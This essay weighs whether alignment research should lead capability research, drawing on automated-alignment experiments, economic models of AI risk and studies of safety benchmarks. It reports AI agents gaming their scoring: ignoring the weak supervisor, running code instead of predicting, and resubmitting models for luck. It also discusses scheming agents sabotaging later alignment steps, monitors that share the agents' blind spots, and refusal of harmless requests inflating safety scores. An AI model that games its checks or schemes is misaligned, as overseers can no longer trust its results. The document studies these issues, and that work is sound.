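Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the answers. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

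PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's performance, *C* is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's performance after training under the weak model's supervision. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 75%, the strong model has recovered 0.75 of the gap between *W* and *C*.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000. The agents designed the experiments, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that people chose the problem and the scoring rule.

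To check the agents' work, the team removed the correct answers from their workspaces and scored their predictions on a separate server. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test, and the score of 0.97 is probably too high. The team therefore tried the two best methods on other kinds of tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the model worse at coding.

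The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. Another was supposed to predict whether computer code was correct, but ran it instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

For the second experiment, the team behind *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* set five agents to work on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried out their ideas in half-hour training runs. Each idea had to pass several checks:

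- One AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model.
- A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description of it.
- A separate program scored the trained model, including on a test that the agents never saw.
- For the best methods, an automated auditor held conversations with the model that were designed to provoke bad behaviour.

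On the unseen test, the agents' best method beat the untreated model for all ten failures. A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and the team reported none of the 39 as its best method.

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for the same failure. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of about 150, while the human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

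The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closest to what the companies plan, which is to use each generation of AI to align the next. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early version's score on that kind of audit, so the result may overstate how well aligned the model became. The two models were only two points apart on an index of capability, at 156 and 158, so the experiment is little evidence about much larger gaps.

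Both experiments used problems with a clear score, and Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems are less neat. Alignment may also gain less than capability from automated research, because failures that appear only after days of work take a long time to measure, while capability researchers usually get feedback sooner.

### Whether people can trust the AI researchers

A developer who uses AI to align the next system has to trust that AI, but alignment research is supposed to establish that trust. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first confirm that one AI agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). That agent then helps them assess a more capable agent, which helps them assess the next. If the first agent is scheming, it could sabotage every later step.

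Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if no agent is scheming. Much alignment research involves questions that people often misjudge, such as how well a test predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. If developers train agents on people's approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice. Later experiments may not expose such a mistake until a company has released a dangerous system.

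Combining results is also difficult because studies can share the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, and ten studies each produce evidence that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. The chance of scheming falls to about 0.1% if the studies are independent, but remains 50% if they all rely on the same mistaken idea of how AI systems work. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share such a mistake.

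Carlsmith had taken a more hopeful view a year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argued that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. AI could do a large amount of this work first, and the results could help people safely automate the more conceptual parts. A reader objected in a comment that ordinary science also goes wrong when researchers do not realise they are measuring the wrong thing, and that noticing this takes conceptual work.

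Developers can also avoid some of the circularity by relying on tests instead of the agent's good intentions. If a training method works on a test the agent has never seen, the agent's motives matter much less. But the tests have to measure the right thing, and other AI systems often help run them. In the experiment on ten failures, the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents, so it could have missed the same problems they did.

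Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research that people finished too recently for it to be in the agents' training data. They also suggest having non-experts supervise work that experts can then mark. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones will eventually help train agents on questions without a clear score. These ideas may work, but Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress so far on training agents for tasks that people cannot judge reliably.

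Some supporters argue that there is no alternative. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research describes the companies' fear that without AI's help humanity will be "left in the dust". This fear is a reason to automate alignment research if capability keeps accelerating, but a much weaker one if developers can slow down.

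The circularity objection is therefore weaker when AI searches for ways to fix a failure that people can measure. It is much stronger when people rely on AI to decide whether the next system is safe, and neither experiment tested that use.

### Whether capability leads in practice

Critics say companies use talk of joint progress to justify a race. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki published his call for slowdowns three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

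Joint development requires capability research to wait when alignment falls behind. Pachocki wants companies to scale up their systems only as far as confidence in safety allows, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing the limit. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, an outside assessment, likewise lists slowing or stopping capability research when necessary among the conditions for the plan to work. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it paused access to its long-running model.

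Anthropic has also said it wants the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up, as Scientific American reported in June 2026. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a passage in which the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But this does not restrain the company until its rivals act.

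Pachocki believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". If he is right, even joint development will soon require a slowdown. Supporters of joint development would let capability research speed up again once developers had enough evidence that the next system was safe, while supporters of putting alignment first would have developers wait until they had largely solved alignment for much more capable systems too.

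## The case against holding capability research back

People oppose holding capability research back for two reasons. Some think the danger from advanced AI is remote or that the usual account of it is wrong, so a delay would prevent little harm. Others accept that AI could kill everyone but still want it soon, because during a delay people would go on dying of diseases that AI might cure, economies would grow more slowly, and a rival country might take the lead. Proof that AI is dangerous would therefore answer only the first argument.

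### The view that the danger is distant or misdescribed

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison holds only if general AI is very far away. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, which animals got from evolution. Their argument may address the fear of a machine that wants power for its own sake, but it does not address Soares's concern that a system with almost any goal may resist being switched off.

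The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the products built with them and from people's use of those products. Products and working habits change slowly even when methods improve suddenly. Electric power did little for factories until their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines and retrained the workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

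Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. One company's sepsis detection tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because it used a misleading clue, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and the regulation that follows them, to keep adoption slow in medicine and similar fields. They think people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

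The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. One study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. More importantly, AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have it. Recursive self-improvement could therefore advance far before most of the economy had adopted the new models.

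Both sides could be right about what they measure. The journalist Derek Thompson, who criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor on safety, agrees with them that economic growth and employment so far look as they would if AI were a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with wide use. If AI agents could seize control inside the company that built them, as in Christiano's scenario, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent it.

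The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that slow diffusion is no defence against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm. It still favours resilience over restrictions on models. Openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones, so it argues that restrictions would delay misuse by a few months at most unless governments also controlled what companies and researchers may publish. Resilience would include using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids before attackers do, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

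Opponents of holding capability research back cite computer security as their main precedent. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and people responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could use a computer. This is good evidence about dangers that arrive as many separate attacks, since defenders learn from each one, but weak evidence about a permanent loss of control, because nobody would be able to learn from that.

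### How much risk faster growth is worth

Someone who accepts the danger has to compare it with what AI could bring. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what chance of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how much people gain from extra consumption once they are already fairly rich. He uses a standard utility function, which measures how good a year of life is for someone who consumes an amount *c*:

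*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

When *γ* is 1, the last term becomes log *c*. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life worth more than death. The number *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half of what it was when *γ* is 1, a quarter when it is 2 and an eighth when it is 3.

When *γ* is above 1, utility never exceeds *ū*, however rich a person becomes. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with the values that American government agencies use. If *γ* is 2, then *ū* is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of its present level.

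Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. People discount the future by 1% a year, and a further 1% die each year, so the value of future years shrinks by 2% a year in all. Adding up utility over time gives:

- without AI, 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- with AI, 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

If AI carries a single, immediate extinction risk *δ*, it is worth having when (1 − *δ*) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is about 4.9%. Growth adds so little because people already have 325 of the 350 that infinite consumption would give them. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1%.

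Jones repeats the calculation for other values of *γ*, and for AI that also halves the death rate:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Lost growth is therefore a weak reason to accept a serious risk of extinction unless *γ* is close to 1. Longer life is a much stronger reason, because its value does not shrink in the same way when people get richer. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so the last column applies only to very large medical advances.

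In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. That risk is too high to accept for growth alone when *γ* is 2 or 3, but well within the acceptable range if AI would double the length of human life.

### Spending to reduce the risk

A society that does not want to delay AI could spend money on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and calculates how much to spend. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by restricting economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head of about $85,000.

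What society should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. The risk that remains after each person spends *x* is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, *N* is the number of people and *α* is how effective the spending is. In the main case the risk is 1% over the next decade and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part.

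With these figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones chose the figures for illustration, so he also ran ten million simulations in which the main ones varied widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

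These results count only the interests of people alive now. When Jones also gives weight to a future population as large as the present one, the best level of spending in the main case rises to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the distant future, justifies much more government spending against catastrophes.

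This argument supports far more alignment research, which a government could fund without slowing capability research. But it also weakens the claim that a slowdown would cost too much. The "spending" in the Covid comparison was mostly lost output, and output lost by slowing AI could count the same way. Whether a slowdown was worth that loss would depend on how much it lowered the risk.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

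In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that people alive today could rationally accept a high risk to get superintelligence soon. He compares them to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure disease and ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

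(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year lowers the chance of a disastrous launch, but some people die before they can benefit. His formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

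*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. Slow progress makes people accept more danger, because waiting achieves less:

| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
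|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The death rate in this model exaggerates the harm of short delays. A constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. By Bostrom's own daily figure, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be well over ten years, even allowing for a death rate that rises as people now alive grow older.

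Other assumptions matter just as much. When the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain count for much less, and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch at once. Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life matters less to people who already have many, which usually lengthens the wait, but in most cases not by much.

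### When a pause is worth most

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful just after general AI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have general AI itself, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first, and progress to slow again after that.

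In one version of the model, general AI is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. The yearly rate then jumps to 70% for about four months, drops to 25% for the following year, and falls back to 5% and later to 2%. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods of fast progress. If people could also choose when general AI arrives, the best policy, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

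This is nearly the reverse of putting alignment first, and it rests on the same claim as the case for joint development, that safety research goes much faster with the right kind of system to study. It also depends on the model's assumption that all the risk from AI comes at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished but undeployed superintelligence. If the system could take over from inside the laboratory, or if thieves could steal it during the pause, building it would already be dangerous. Hurrying to build it would then shorten the time in which researchers could safely work on alignment.

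Tests during the pause would help only if their results could change the decision. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model in which people do not know how dangerous the system is and learn a little from each test. In the scenario with general AI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch earlier.

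Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. A ban might drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But that also means it cannot last longer than the lead, which he puts at a few months.

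### Whose interests count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone who is not yet alive, though he acknowledges that a full assessment would have to include them. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. In the paper's simplest model, any generation with 40 years left should indeed accept a 96% chance of extinction in return for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. If several generations had taken that gamble, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. Another reader found the focus on existing people unpersuasive. Bostrom replied that it may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that he was studying that part separately without endorsing it as the whole.

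In Jones's model, giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. Suppose that AI brings infinite consumption and *γ* is 2. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not raise life expectancy. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

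That result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a delayed and safer AI would bring the same long lives, later generations would lose very little from the delay but everything from extinction. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely. But Shulman and Thornley warn that this reasoning, followed to its conclusion, would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and they think democratic governments cannot adopt it.

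People alive now do not all have the same interests either. An early launch makes most sense for those who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculations also leave out what people want. Many care about their descendants, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but Häggström would require it from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

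### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Both economic models are very sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of Jones's model, society chooses how many years to use AI, and each year of use brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. With *γ* at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years. In that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy is not to use AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can yet measure the real risk well enough to tell whether it is 1% or 2%.

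Jones's main calculations also leave out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer, although he notes that this could justify a delay. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* includes that possibility. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that some delay was best in certain cases.

Supporters of the alignment-first view can go further, because they expect research to reduce the risk differently. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls steadily each year. In Soares's account of serial research, it might hardly change for decades and then drop sharply when researchers finish the last piece. In that case, a pause of a year or two would achieve almost nothing, but a long enough one could remove most of the risk.

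Bostrom's own figures can justify such a pause. Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk and 25 years of research would remove it completely. Launching today would give people an average of 700 more years of life. If they wait, about 54% of them survive to the launch even at his high death rate, and the average rises to about 770 years. At that risk, waiting is better for any delay of up to 29 years. With a 10% risk, waiting is better only if the delay is no longer than a little over four years, so on these figures a 25-year programme of alignment research would take more years of life from people now alive than it saved.

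## Whether the two kinds of research can be separated

Supporters of the alignment-first view want funders to back alignment research and companies or governments to restrain capability research, so they need a way to tell the two apart. They can sort research by what the researchers intend, what it leads to, or what it studies, but each test misclassifies some work. A donor can choose projects with only a vague boundary, but a regulator needs a precise one because companies will look for loopholes.

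### Intention, effect and subject matter

The simplest test counts research as alignment work if the people doing it mainly want to make AI aligned. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that nobody could then classify a paper without knowing its author's motives. His example is Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone, but suspects that Olah is also more curious about the networks for their own sake than most alignment researchers are. The test also counts training a frontier model as alignment work if the team does it to study the model's alignment, even if the model becomes the most capable in the world. One defender of the test replied that people usually state their motives, and that the test is meant to persuade researchers to change fields. But if grants depended on motives, applicants would have a reason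 to claim the right ones.

Categorizing research by its effects avoids that problem, but effects are hard to foresee. Ngo points out that physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on earth. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Taken literally, the test counts work on cheaper chips as alignment research, because a chatbot trained with more computing power usually gives people more of what they ask for. Debate is also hard to categorize. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as an alignment method, but in their experiment it also made image classification more accurate.

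Ngo prefers to classify research by subject matter. He defines alignment research as work that focuses on the worst a model might do, not its average performance, and that tries to understand the processing behind the model's behaviour. Capability research is the opposite on both counts, and most machine-learning research is neither, since it improves performance on narrow tasks. This definition makes the distinction a matter of degree, but it still classifies some work oddly. The AI agents that reduced ten known alignment failures searched for training methods that scored well on tests of behaviour, so their work falls somewhat short of alignment research as Ngo defines it. A discovery about how models reason would come close to his definition, even if engineers used it to build a model that reasons better.

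Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment and capability research helps individuals choose what to work on but is too weak to base a society's policy on. If alignment researchers had to show that their work never helped capability, they would get nothing done, just as nobody could develop renewable energy if they weren't allowed to emit any carbon. A critic answered that society could instead ban the training of very large models until most researchers agreed on a safe design. Such a ban would be much easier to enforce than a rule separating the two kinds of research, but Ngo thinks that solving alignment without experiments would be like asking medieval theologians to work out physics.

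Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition of capability research that could support limits on computing power. They consider it impossible to predict whether each project will advance capability, so they want a rule that experts can apply consistently and that slows AI progress even when companies relabel their work. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both requirements, but would leave no computing power for safety work. They therefore allow exceptions and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let dangerous work through.

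This is probably the most usable approach for a regulator, but it treats activities that need little computing power as negligible. Such an activity might produce an important algorithm, and algorithms are what Christiano most fears will be stolen.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of research that counts as both alignment and capability work. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed RLHF for language models with alignment in mind, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

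In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. More ambitious alignment methods, such as debate, also require a model to learn from human judgements that are expensive to collect. Many researchers thought such learning was impractical, so they had little interest in problems that might arise later, such as that people cannot always judge an action's consequences. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that research on the harder problems could begin.

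He accepts that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI, but guesses that it brought powerful AI closer by only roughly a few days. He argues that other people would have developed RLHF once it had commercial value, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thinks that avoiding the method would have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress would have come more abruptly later.

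Oliver Habryka, a critic in the comments, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until it became clear that Habryka meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano still estimated that general AI would have arrived only 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into general AI and that Google and Microsoft would start to race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF sped up general AI by at least 4–8 weeks.

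Two comparisons bear on how much RLHF contributed, but neither isolates its effect. The first is between two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the earlier model. The later model may also have had different initial training. The second comparison involves Sydney, a Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, apparently without RLHF. Habryka called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly. Others blamed poor training by Microsoft instead, since Sydney repeated itself more than other models without RLHF did.

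A delay of a few weeks matters little if general AI is decades away. The benefit is just as uncertain. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He concedes that researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other problems in the meantime. He also warns against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as when a model's answers to users leave out information the model has learned.

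### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to measure the overlap in *Safetywashing*. They tested whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are simply the more capable ones. If so, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

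They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models. They rescaled the results so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

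where *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. This single number captured 71% of the variation in the models' results, so models that are good at one of these tasks tend to be good at the others.

They then compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

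Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and *ρ* is 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was about 0.68.

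| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Recognising what is morally right | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
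| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. These included tests of whether people like a model's answers, which RLHF trains models to do well on. Scores on tests of moral knowledge also rose with capability, but scores on tests of how models behave often did not. More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing and more inclined to flatter their users. Strongly negative correlations are also a link to capability, since they show particular dangers growing along with it.

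A small change in how a safety property is scored can change how strongly it correlates with capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on how often the model is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the other. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears safer. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with accuracy in language models was 0.96 for the Brier score and only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

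These correlations are across different models, so they do not show that safety research and capability research are inseparable. A training method can make one model more truthful without making it more capable, which researchers can check by testing the model before and after the training. Ren and colleagues know this, but they expect people to ignore the condition that capability stay the same once a benchmark becomes popular. The correlations may also partly reflect who builds the models, because companies with the money to build the most capable systems can also afford more safety training.

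*Safetywashing* suggests funding work on safety problems that persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. This supports part of the alignment-first view, since some safety properties evidently do not improve automatically with capability. But Ren and colleagues also criticize abstract alignment theory, calling it counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. They found that verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

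### What later measurements changed

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

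They also found a problem that *Safetywashing* had not examined. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same safety property often rank models differently, in many cases with little or no relation between the rankings. How benchmarks were scored predicted their agreement better than what they tested. One widely used bias test includes questions such as which of a man and a woman who go to the gym together is strong, when the text does not say. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on this test resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests, yet this score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

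*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that, across 134 models, a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in scores on eight safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%. One of the three combined refusing harmful requests with refusing harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's refusal score by making it more likely to refuse any request. If safety has several parts that vary separately, a government cannot rely on a single score to judge when alignment is far enough ahead for capability research to resume.

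Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that, for AI agents, the link between safety scores and capability depends on the safety measure. One benchmark asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. The headline score is also easy to inflate, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested. Small samples can also mislead. A correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models became 0.02 when the team looked at 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 models, so its weaker correlations deserve little confidence, but those around 0.8 are much harder to attribute to chance.

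Other recent tests mostly find that more capable models behave little more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on average harm. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), however, which tests agents that operate a computer, models better at following instructions also tended to act more safely, although the comparison left out tasks that the agents failed to carry out.

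### How much safety research there is

Most counts cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment because it includes misuse. Each also draws its line in a different place.

| What is counted | Safety's share or size | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, 2026 | 999 of 11,979, or 8.3% | Work that a language model classed as AI safety from the title and abstract; fairness and hallucination excluded |
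| People at AI safety organisations, 2025 | About 600 technical and 500 other full-time staff | Mostly work at organisations known for AI safety |
| Staff at four AI companies, March 2026 | About 373 of more than 11,000, or 3.4% | Safety-oriented jobs |
| Anthropic's computing power for AI research, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Anthropic's own classification |

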